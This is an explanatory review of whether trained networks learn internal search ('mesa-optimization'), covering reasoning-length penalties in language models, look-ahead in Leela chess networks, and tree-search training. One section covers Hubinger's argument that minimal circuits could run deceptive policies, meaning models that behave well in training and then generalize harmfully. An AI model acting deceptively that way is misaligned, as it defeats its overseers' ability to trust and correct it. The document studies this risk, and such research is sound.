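The longest chain of computation behind any transformer output is limited by the number of layers, even though the model can look back at its activity on earlier tokens. This is because each layer can use only what lower layers computed, whether for the current token or an earlier one. Anokhin and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this limit makes transformers with a fixed number of layers less powerful than general recurrent networks.

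In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Each token becomes input to the bottom layer, so later computation can build on a finished result. A 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 40,000 layers in sequence. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, whereas the DRC passes 19,200 numbers from each move to the next. But the language model can keep adding tokens, and it can reread any of them as long as they remain in its input.

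A model can search by writing out its reasoning. For example, a model asked to find two whole numbers that add up to 17 and multiply to 60 can write that 8 × 9 is 72, which is too large, then that 7 × 10 is 70, and continue until it reaches 5 × 12. The text contains the candidates, the test and the choice. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) lists several behaviors of this kind, including verification (checking an intermediate result), backtracking (recognizing an error or dead end and trying another approach) and backward chaining (working backward from the desired result to what would produce it, much as the DRC extends some of its routes backward from a target).

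Whether a model that searches by writing out its reasoning counts as a learned optimizer in the 2019 sense depends on what we count as the system, because the definition requires the system to search internally. If the system is the network alone, most of the search happens outside it, since each pass through the network produces only one more token. But Hubinger and colleagues treat saving and recalling information as part of how a learned algorithm works, and written reasoning has the same function as a recurrent network's saved activity. Programmers wrote the loop that feeds each token back to the model, but the loop does not search, and it works the same way when the model is writing a poem.

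It seems more reasonable to count the network and the text it writes as one system. That system performs learned optimization if training produced the search procedure and the written steps determine the answer. Its objective can also be explicit, since the problem often states it. Researchers can test whether the steps matter by editing them and seeing whether the answer changes, just as they edit activations to test an internal plan. But even if the steps matter, search in the text is not evidence that the model compares plans internally within a single pass.

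In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), transformers check each step as they write it and reject those they label wrong. When the format requires this checking, the designers have built in part of the search, as in TreeQN.

### What happens without a length penalty

Reinforcement learning tends to make written reasoning longer. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had no previous training in reasoning. The rewards depended only on giving the right answer in the right format. The researchers found the first sentence containing the correct answer, then counted the words related to checking that came before and after that sentence. Both counts and accuracy rose during training.

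The checks before the answer may have helped the model find it. Those after it could not have, although they might have kept the model from changing a correct answer. The result fits the prediction that networks will search more when thinking time is not penalized, but it also shows that they then write a lot of text that contributes little. Word counts don't distinguish search from this text very well.

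### What length penalties remove

Long answers take a lot of computation to generate, so researchers have tried many ways to shorten them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, started with a simple method. They continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model but cut off its answers at a fixed length and marked unfinished ones wrong. The table shows the results on four sets of mathematics problems, and separately on the hardest set, from the AIME competition.

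| Limit in training (tokens) | Average length (tokens) | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,177 | 56.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 | 2,915 | 55.3% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 | 2,009 | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 | 1,646 | 49.4% | 19.2% |

The first limit removed 71% of the text and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average, so much of the original reasoning was unnecessary for these problems. Accuracy fell most on the hardest problems. Before the extra training, over 75% of the model's AIME answers were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on an easier set.

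Liu and colleagues then replaced the cutoff with a bonus for correct answers shorter than a target length. They set separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems and adjusted them during training. This method raised the model's AIME accuracy by 6.1 percentage points and cut its token use by 63%. Backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10%, but verification stayed about as common as before.

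Backtracking is the part of written reasoning that most resembles search, so its decline is in the direction Hubinger and colleagues predicted. Accuracy still improved, and there are at least two possible explanations. The models may have stopped revising approaches that were already correct, or they may have learned to choose a good approach the first time. In the second case, training would have replaced some search with heuristics, as in the 2019 argument. Testing the models on unfamiliar kinds of problem might help separate these explanations, since heuristics tuned to the training problems should be less reliable there.

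The pattern was different with another method. *Leash* (2025) reports that a length penalty shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to AIME problems from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Expressions such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" fell from 9.38 to 3.69. If these are counts per answer, as they appear to be, the rate was 0.56 per thousand tokens before the penalty and 0.60 after it. In that case, the model rethought less only because it wrote less, not because the penalty targeted rethinking in particular.

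The size and form of the penalty matter. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 point minus a small amount for each token, and a wrong answer earns nothing. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) finds that this often lowers performance, partly because the penalty does not match the difficulty of the problem. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. A length penalty also shortened the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model much more than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, possibly because a larger model can do more of the work within each token.

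The most systematic comparison comes from Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained three small models with penalties of different strengths and kept the rest of the training the same. One of their penalties is:

reward = *c* − β × *length* × max(*a*, 1/*G*)

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *a* is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed, *G* is the number of attempts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty per token is four times as large on a problem the model solves 80% of the time as on one it solves 20% of the time.

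In many of the tests, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. A four-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of AIME problems when it used about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% when it was trained without a penalty and used over 12,000. However, one model did as well or slightly better without a penalty.

Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. As the reasoning got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stopped improving or begun to fall. Longer reasoning also made the model's answers more scattered. For example, if a model gives the right answer in 4 of 10 attempts and a different wrong answer in each of the other six, its most common answer is right, although most of its attempts fail. A penalty that improves individual answers can therefore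 still remove reasoning that helps make the right answer the most common one.

Together, these experiments show that a penalty can reduce search-like text, sometimes with no loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence about the time-penalty prediction as a whole, because counts of words and correct answers cannot show what happened to the removed reasoning. It may have been useless, training may have turned it into heuristics, or the model may now do some of it in its layers without writing it out. In that last case, the penalty would have moved search from readable text into internal activity that is hard to interpret.

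### The smallest circuit

Hubinger and colleagues extended the reasoning about time penalties to the extreme case and conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates.

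The idea came from Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, who had asked the narrower question of whether the smallest circuit for a problem could be a "daemon", a system with a goal of its own that solves the problem only because doing so serves that goal. Suppose a circuit predicts the weather well because it reasons that good predictors survive. A circuit that predicted the weather without this reasoning would presumably be smaller, so the smallest circuit should contain no such reasoning.

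Christiano did not have a proof, and saw two main obstacles to finding one. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and the daemon's reasoning might be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient procedure could remove it. In that case, a proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it.

Even if Christiano's intuition is right, it doesn't establish the 2019 conjecture. A circuit might search for good answers to the problem without having a separate goal, and removing any ulterior reasoning would leave that search in place. To rule this out, someone would have to show that storing the results of search, or some set of heuristics, always takes fewer gates than searching.

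Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that a preference for small circuits would not guarantee safety. "Deceptive" here covers any model that behaves well in training and then generalizes in a harmful way. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume there is a set of tasks for which the smallest adequate circuit first searches for a good policy and then runs it. An example might be classifying images according to a set of labeled examples, where the circuit has to learn from the examples it receives.
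2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins by selecting one of them at random. A circuit's average performance on the large task is the same as its average over the original set, so the same circuit is still the smallest.
4. That circuit is therefore the smallest one for a single task, and it sometimes runs a deceptive policy.

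The argument depends on the possibility that an efficient learning procedure finds inefficient policies. Pressure for a small circuit favors an efficient procedure, but if that procedure selects policies with short descriptions, for instance, it might find a slow one that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own.

The third step is sound but contributes little to the argument. As one commenter pointed out, it uses no facts about deception or search and would apply equally to any other property of a circuit. It shows that the question about one task and the question about a set of tasks have the same answer, but not what that answer is.

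The first assumption is the doubtful one. A circuit that searches for a policy and runs it is already a mesa-optimizer, so anyone who accepts the assumption has rejected the 2019 conjecture. Hubinger supported the assumption by pointing out that people use machine learning for such tasks. A commenter replied that people do this because they don't know the solution, and the smallest circuit could contain the solution without learning it.

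Hubinger answered that a circuit has to include every solution it might need. If a learning procedure takes 10 million gates and the stored solution for each task takes 1,000, learning uses fewer gates than storage once there are more than 10,000 tasks. Hubinger also gave the example of finding the lowest point of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, where it is hard to see how a table of answers could beat something like gradient descent once there are enough functions.

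The commenter accepted that a table would eventually do worse than learning, but expected a combination of very good heuristics to beat it. Vendrov's argument that search uses computation inefficiently supports this view. Nobody has proved which view is right for any realistic set of tasks. The second assumption, that the search would find a deceptive policy, is also unproved.

A proof about the smallest circuit would still not apply directly to the time penalties that developers use. Every gate in a circuit counts toward its size, whether or not a particular input needs it. A program can store an enormous table and read only one row, so a penalty on running time discourages stored answers much less than a penalty on circuit size does. Written reasoning is more like the program in this respect, since a model can write a lot for one problem and almost nothing for another. Ordinary training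 favors simple functions as well as limiting computation, so Christiano doubted that the question about the smallest circuit had much practical importance in itself.

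## Look-ahead in a chess network trained with tree search

Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, is a good test case because its network plays strongly even when it chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. It cannot write out its reasoning, so any look-ahead has to happen inside those layers. The network normally runs inside a search that programmers wrote, which complicates any comparison with the 2019 prediction about hard-coded search.

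### How Leela searches and learns

Leela recreates AlphaZero, the program introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its single network has a policy output, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value output, which estimates how the game will end.

Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to decide which lines of play to examine. It builds a tree of positions starting from the current one. In each round, the search follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into the value of every move along the path, reversing the sign at each step because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

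Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule that Leela uses to pick a move at each position in the tree. It takes the move with the highest total of:

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the probability that the policy output gave it, *N* is the number of times the search has visited it, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy output likes and the search has neglected. Suppose *c* is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits to three possible moves:

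| Move | Policy probability (*P*) | Visits (*N*) | Average value (*Q*) | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet rook move | 60% | 80 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Queen trade | 35% | 18 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Knight sacrifice | 5% | 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The search tries the sacrifice next. If the average values stayed the same, the sacrifice would get about 450 of the first 600 visits, and the program would play it even though the policy output gave it a probability of only 5%.

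Training turns this discovery into a lesson for the network:

1. The network, which starts with random weights, guides the search for both sides of a game.
2. For each position in the game, the program records each move's share of the visits and, later, the result of the game.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its policy output matches the visit shares and its value output matches the result.
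4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

Silver and colleagues combine the two aims of step 3 in one loss:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ πₐ log *p*ₐ + a penalty on large weights

Here *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the network's estimate of it, πₐ is the share of visits that went to move *a*, and *p*ₐ is the probability that the policy output gave that move. In the example, training would push the probability of the sacrifice from 5% toward 75%. The network is trained on the final shares, not on the lines that the search examined, so it could learn to match the shares with better heuristics or by looking ahead itself.

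The network in most of the studies below learned from games that an earlier Leela network had played with search, not from its own games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a newer Leela network in a similar way in *Chessformer*, using games played with a search of 600 positions per move.

All of these studies examine the policy network on its own, mostly by running it without search. It is still a strong player. Monroe and colleagues' network solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles by playing the move with the highest policy probability. But the network was not trained to play this way. As *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out, its training games came from a player that used search, and a weaker player without search will reach different positions.

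### One puzzle inside the network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a Leela network with 109 million parameters, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a word. Researchers can therefore examine the activity at each square separately.

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. A player who considered only the first two moves would see White lose the knight but would miss the checkmate.

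The researchers altered the position only at h6, which is on the rook's path up the board from h4, so a piece there could block the mate. They then patched activity from the altered version into the network's run on the original position, one square and one layer at a time.

In the early layers, the replacement did the most damage at h6, as expected, since nothing else on the board had changed. In the middle layers it did the most damage at h4, where the rook would arrive two moves later, and in the late layers at g6, where the knight was about to land. The network apparently used the change at h6 to reassess the rook move, then used the rook move to choose the knight move.

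### The evidence across many puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. They kept those in which Leela gave each of the winning side's moves at least a 50% chance, a tiny network of 390,000 parameters gave none of them more than 10%, and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. For each one, they searched for a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the tiny network's output, so that comparing the two positions would isolate information that Leela used but the weaker network did not.

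The pattern from the knight puzzle held on average. In layer 10, replacing the activity at the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also replaced the activity at the most affected square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. This lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

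A single attention head, L12H12, helps carry information from the third move to the first. In 29.8% of puzzles, the strongest of its 4,096 connections between squares ran from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

Other heads seem to compute the effects of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked information leaving the square where the moving piece would land, but only in the heads for that type of piece. This lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

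Finally, the researchers trained a probe to read the third move from the network's activity. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Its accuracy was high partly because the puzzles were chosen so that Leela solved all of them and each had one clear winning line.

The puzzle selection also matters for the other results. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the key connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other 4,095 connections combined. Some of these mechanisms may therefore be specialized for sacrifices.

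Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, did not test whether the network compares different lines, and could not describe the full algorithm. Their results are good evidence of look-ahead, since future moves affect the present choice, but they leave open whether Leela searches.

### Longer lines and rival moves

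*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. The target square of the fifth move also affected the network's first move in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh move had a small effect, and a probe could decode it only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one, so it seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

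Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. L12H12 was most active when a player moved to a square, the opponent captured there, and the player continued somewhere else. It responded whether this pattern began at the first move or the third, which suggests a procedure that the network can reuse at different depths. But L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more when it did not. A general-purpose search would have less need for separate heads for these two cases.

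To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves at least a 30% chance. Each move had its own likely continuation, and the important squares of the two lines did not overlap. When Cruz disrupted the activity at the square where the alternative line's third move would land, the network often became more likely to choose the main line's first move. Disrupting the main line's third-move square often had the opposite effect.

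The network thus seems to represent and use the continuations of two different moves, which is closer to search than anything in the original study. However, the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so lowering the probability of one move automatically raises those of the others. The network could therefore produce this result without comparing the two outcomes. Cruz also cautions that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

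In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the whole computation of BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained substitutes for its layers that break the activity into thousands of features, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each candidate move, they found the 100 features that most influenced its probability.

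Different moves relied on largely different features. For the network's top two moves in a position, the average overlap was 7%, meaning the moves shared about 13 of every 100 features each relied on. When the network strongly favored one move, the overlap was below 2%. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for the other move. Lin and colleagues call this "parallel reasoning".

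A search could follow several lines in parallel, but a large collection of heuristics would also work in parallel if each rule supported its own move. The network's design also encourages separate computation for each move, because it calculates a move's final score only from the activity at the squares where the move starts and ends. If the features for rival moves hardly influence one another, there is little sign that the network compares the moves before it calculates their final scores.

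One of Lin and colleagues' examples shows that the network can fall far short of a reliable search. White could give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move only a 28.8% chance and preferred a pawn capture. When the researchers copied the feature for "defended by the opponent's rook" to h7, the chance of the queen move fell to 9.3%, so the network was taking Black's defenses into account. But when they removed a feature that registered White's pawn on g2, which had no part in the mate, the chance rose to 90.6%. That pawn would have made no difference to a program that tried each legal move and checked for mate.

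Such failures are rare. Without search, BT4 solved 99.6% of puzzles with a mate in one move, 97.0% with a mate in two and 70.7% with a mate in five. The decline with depth is consistent with limited look-ahead, although deeper puzzles are also harder to solve with heuristics.

### Solutions that late layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues looked for similar failures in the network Jenner and colleagues had studied. They adapted the logit lens to chess to show, for each layer, which move the network would have played if the remaining layers had contributed nothing.

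They found many puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at a middle or late layer but the full network played something else. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. With 15 layers, a correct move will sometimes rank first by chance. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first until the final part of the last layer displaced it.

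Most of the correct moves that the network forgot were forcing moves, either checks or captures. In 68.3% of the puzzles, it played a quiet move instead. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and nearly half ended in checkmate.

The look-ahead mechanism was still active in these positions. The third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting the key connection in L12H12 again lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also examined the puzzles in which look-ahead was clearly present and the correct move ranked first after the second-last layer. Cutting the connection displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these. The other solutions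 may have depended on different heads, or partly on heuristics.

To find out what replaced the solutions, the researchers used measures of king safety and threats from an older version of the chess program Stockfish. They calculated how much the moves favored at each layer would change these measures. The moves favored at early and middle layers tended toward attack, while those favored at late layers did more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

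They then edited the activity at the second-to-last layer to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. They had derived the direction of the edit from ordinary positions, not from puzzles. With this edit, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which supports the idea that a learned preference for safe play had displaced the solutions. But the edit may have done more than uncover them, because in a separate, general set of puzzles the network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Many puzzles involve sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive helps with puzzles in general.

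The late layers cause some mistakes, but they make the network stronger overall. Sandmann and colleagues cut the network off at different layers and had the resulting versions play one another. Their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, rose from 1,082 after 11 layers to 1,670 after 14 and 2,268 for the full network. A preference for safety is sensible in most games but leads to mistakes in unusual positions where a sacrifice wins.

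The training objective does not explain the failures either. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play that move.

### From look-ahead to optimization

Leela looks ahead in at least some positions, but the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires search and an explicit objective.

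To count as search, a network's move scores must come from evaluating where the moves lead. Picking the move with the highest score is not enough, because every policy network does this, including one made entirely of heuristics. Cruz's puzzles with two rival lines suggest that Leela sometimes evaluates two moves this way at once, but nobody has found a general procedure in Leela that does it. The evidence is weaker than for the Sokoban-playing DRC, where researchers traced the competition between routes to particular weights.

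Leela's value output provides another way to judge how thoroughly the policy network searches. Monroe and colleagues also had their network choose moves by applying the value output to the position after each legal move and picking the best. This raised its puzzle score from 93.5% to 97.2%, using about 20 times as much computation. The extra step would not have helped if the policy network already evaluated the result of every move equally well in a single pass.

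The difference is much larger in the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had chosen, and its value output favored the first in 97.0% of cases.

The value output is also the most obvious candidate for an explicit objective, since it estimates the chances of winning. But Leela's designers built it in, and none of these studies shows that the policy network applies a similar evaluation to future positions. A convincing test would be to find an internal evaluation of a future position, change it from good to bad, and check whether the network switches to another line. Lin and colleagues' rook experiment comes fairly close, but it changed the network's representation of the board rather than its objective.

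The forgotten puzzles show that look-ahead is only one influence on Leela's choice of move, and that a learned preference can outweigh it even when the network has found a checkmate. Leela could still be an optimizer, since people who calculate a winning sacrifice also sometimes lose their nerve and play something safer, and they still searched. But the 2019 safety argument was about systems whose internal search consistently directs what they do, and finding look-ahead inside a network does not establish that it is such a system. A missed win also does not show that the network failed to look ahead, because one edit near the end of the computation was enough to make Leela play most of the winning moves it had discarded.

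## Whether tree search replaces or teaches internal look-ahead

Leela's network learned some look-ahead even though its programmers had already supplied a tree search. This is consistent with the 2019 prediction by Hubinger and colleagues, who wrote that building in a relevant search, such as Monte Carlo tree search, "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers", not that it would eliminate it. In the arrangement they described, the network supplies only the objective and the programmers' algorithm does the optimizing. The stronger that algorithm is, the less the network needs to search by itself.

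### Two arguments about built-in search

The argument for the prediction is that tree search makes internal look-ahead redundant. A chess network used inside a tree search only has to suggest plausible moves and evaluate positions roughly. If the network overlooks a strong reply, the search will probably find it. Internal look-ahead would then improve the program's play very little, and would use layers that could hold better heuristics.

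This argument is strongest when training scores the network and the search together, which AlphaZero-style training does not do. That training pushes the network's policy output to match the share of visits the search gives each move, so a bad guess counts as the network's error even if the search would correct it in play.

To match the tree search in a single pass, the network has to predict what the search will find, so the search might teach the network to look ahead instead of replacing internal look-ahead. Or it might teach only better heuristics.

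Built-in search could still reduce internal look-ahead indirectly, by keeping networks small. A search calls its network hundreds of times per move, so the network's speed matters. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, note that chess engines adapt their evaluation networks for speed. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style player on one eight-GPU computer and started with a very small network because searching with it took less compute. The final network still had only 6.32 million parameters.

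The arguments make different predictions about what happens inside otherwise identical networks:

| Change in training | If search replaces look-ahead | If search teaches look-ahead | If search teaches only heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add search | Weaker look-ahead | Stronger look-ahead | Better moves, but no more look-ahead |
| Let the search run longer | Weaker still | Deeper look-ahead, until the network runs out of layers | Better moves where the longer search changes the answer |

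The findings of Jenner and colleagues show that built-in search does not completely suppress look-ahead. They cannot show whether search reduces it, because nobody has trained the same network without search. Search would have reduced look-ahead if such a network looked five moves ahead, compared with three for Leela's, and increased it if the network looked only one move ahead.

Leela is also a weak test of the first argument, because a released Leela network went through what *Beyond Search-Imitation* calls supervised distillation, in which search acted only as a teacher and never corrected that network's own moves during training.

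Networks trained on human games would not be a clean control either. Monroe and colleagues describe Maia, a set of networks that learned to predict the moves of human players at particular ratings. The players chose those moves without a search program, but they often calculated ahead, so their games also contain the results of search.

### What AlphaZero's network does alone

Hubinger and Shah disagreed about AlphaZero in the 2019 online discussion. Hubinger believed that its policy network played at about International Master level without tree search. He suspected that the network already did some searching internally and would have to do more to match the full program.

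Shah expected heuristics to be enough and thought AlphaZero might already play well without search, depending on what counted as playing well. But Shah agreed that a small hard-coded search would improve any such network, and so expected the best player for a given amount of computation to combine a network with search.

Ruoss and colleagues later measured how much strength these networks lose without search. The policy-only players use only the policy output, and the value-only players use the value output to look one move ahead.

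| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |

AlphaZero's policy network would have to improve by almost 700 Elo points to match AlphaZero with search. Hubinger was right that the network would need something more, but ratings cannot show whether that would be internal search or better heuristics. Leela's policy network is much stronger than AlphaZero's, and the look-ahead found inside a Leela network makes Hubinger's suspicion of internal search more plausible. Shah suspected that a larger network would stop searching, but nobody has tested this in chess.

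### A chess transformer trained on search results

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own networks to reproduce Stockfish 16's evaluations. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the evaluation from the position and the move.

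To choose a move, a program uses the transformer to score each legal move in a single pass through the network, then plays the move with the highest score. Programmers therefore wrote the step that compares moves. This player solved 95.4% of the puzzles, nearly as many as AlphaZero with search, and reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people. Its tournament rating was 2,299, well below Stockfish's 2,711.

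The researchers conclude that transformers can learn an approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. Their transformer can approximate Stockfish's answers on positions it has never seen, which rules out simple memorization. But they did not examine its internal activity, so their evidence does not show that it finds those answers by searching.

They did test the effect of depth, since more layers might allow more search steps. With the number of parameters roughly constant, puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with eight layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. That pattern fits either a shallow internal search or heuristics that need only a limited number of steps.

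In another experiment, the researchers varied the teacher's search time, giving Stockfish between 0.05 and 0.5 seconds per move, and trained a small transformer on each set of evaluations. Puzzle accuracy was 84.0% with the shortest limit and 83.3% with the longest. We might expect accuracy to rise if longer searches taught deeper look-ahead, but Stockfish solved 99.8% of the puzzles even at the shortest limit, so the extra time could correct few mistakes of the kind that puzzles test. The experiment also didn't include a teacher without search.

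Braun found that reducing the search on some positions can make training less effective. One version of the training system predicted which positions needed a long search and searched the others less. For about the same total computation, its training targets agreed better with those of a very deep search, but the resulting players were about 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than those trained with a uniform amount of search.

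Braun suggests that the shortened searches gave results close to the network's own first guess, so the network had little to learn from them. This is compatible with the Stockfish result. A longer search improves training only where it gives a more useful answer, and neither study shows that the trained network learns how the search found that answer.

### Turning search on and off in training

Networks can learn to plan without being trained on the results of a search. The Sokoban agents that Bush and colleagues examined learned from rewards alone and formed plans that controlled their moves. But they differ from Leela in the game they play, their training signal and their network's memory, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of search.

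Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) made a closer comparison in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, using MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and searches through those predictions. They tested it on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, video games and controlling simulated bodies.

Search can help MuZero by providing the targets that the policy learns from, choosing the moves that generate training data, or choosing moves in the final test. The researchers turned these three uses on and off separately. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full system.

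| Search sets the policy targets | Search chooses training moves | Search chooses test moves | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search accounts for 53.3 percentage points of the full score, and the trained network keeps 43.6 of those when it plays without search. In most of these tasks, search therefore helped more during training than during play. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum, where search during play still helped a lot.

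A network that still performs well after the search is removed could be using internal look-ahead or heuristics. Hamrick and colleagues measured only scores, which don't distinguish the two, but some of their other results make heuristics more plausible. Limiting the search to two steps made little difference in most tasks, and performance was still reasonable in Sokoban and Go. Most of what the network learned from search apparently did not depend on seeing long lines of play.

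The experiment also lacks a version with no look-ahead, because even the weakest version used one step of prediction to set its targets. Every version trained its network to predict rewards and values several steps into the future, which might encourage look-ahead whether or not a search is running.

### Whether the lesson is a rule or a pattern

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *When Search Teaches Style*. They added a small tactical program to an AlphaZero-style search for Go and Gomoku, a game won by getting five stones in a row. The program identified urgent moves, such as blocking a row that was about to reach five, and steered the search toward them. The network never received the program's output, so it could learn about these moves only from the search results and the games that followed.

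The researchers turned the tactical program on or off in training, and separately in testing. When it was off in testing, Gomoku networks trained without it found the necessary defense in 13.8% of positions, compared with 26.3% for those trained with it. In Go, the figures were 0.6% and 33.8%. When the program was on in testing, every version tested found nearly all the defenses.

So the networks had learned part of what the tactical program did. To see whether they had learned a general rule, Li and colleagues tested one set of Gomoku networks on unfamiliar arrangements of stones. Training with the tactical program gave a 17.3-percentage-point advantage on familiar kinds of threat, but only 1.3 points on unfamiliar ones. A network that had learned to check what the opponent could do next should have kept more of its advantage. These networks seem to have learned heuristics based on particular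 patterns.

This result may not apply to stronger players, since the Go networks had trained on only about 1,300 games, far fewer than Leela. All versions also used a tree search with 32 simulations, so the experiment varied what guided the search but never removed it. Li and colleagues measured the networks' moves and output probabilities but did not look for internal plans.

Training can teach the search procedure more directly if the training data includes the steps. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a language model trained on search trees written out as text. The model learned to expand positions, evaluate them and carry the results back to the first move in one response. It does search, but it does so in the text, using a procedure that programmers supplied. An AlphaZero-style network gets only the final visit shares from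 the search and would have to discover a procedure for itself.

### The exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a better-trained network can replace in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes and saved copies during training. Jones then tested the copies trained on a nine-by-nine board, letting them search 1 to 512 positions.

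Each tenfold increase in training computation let a player reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much computation during play. This held until the search contained a single position, at which point the network was choosing moves essentially by itself.

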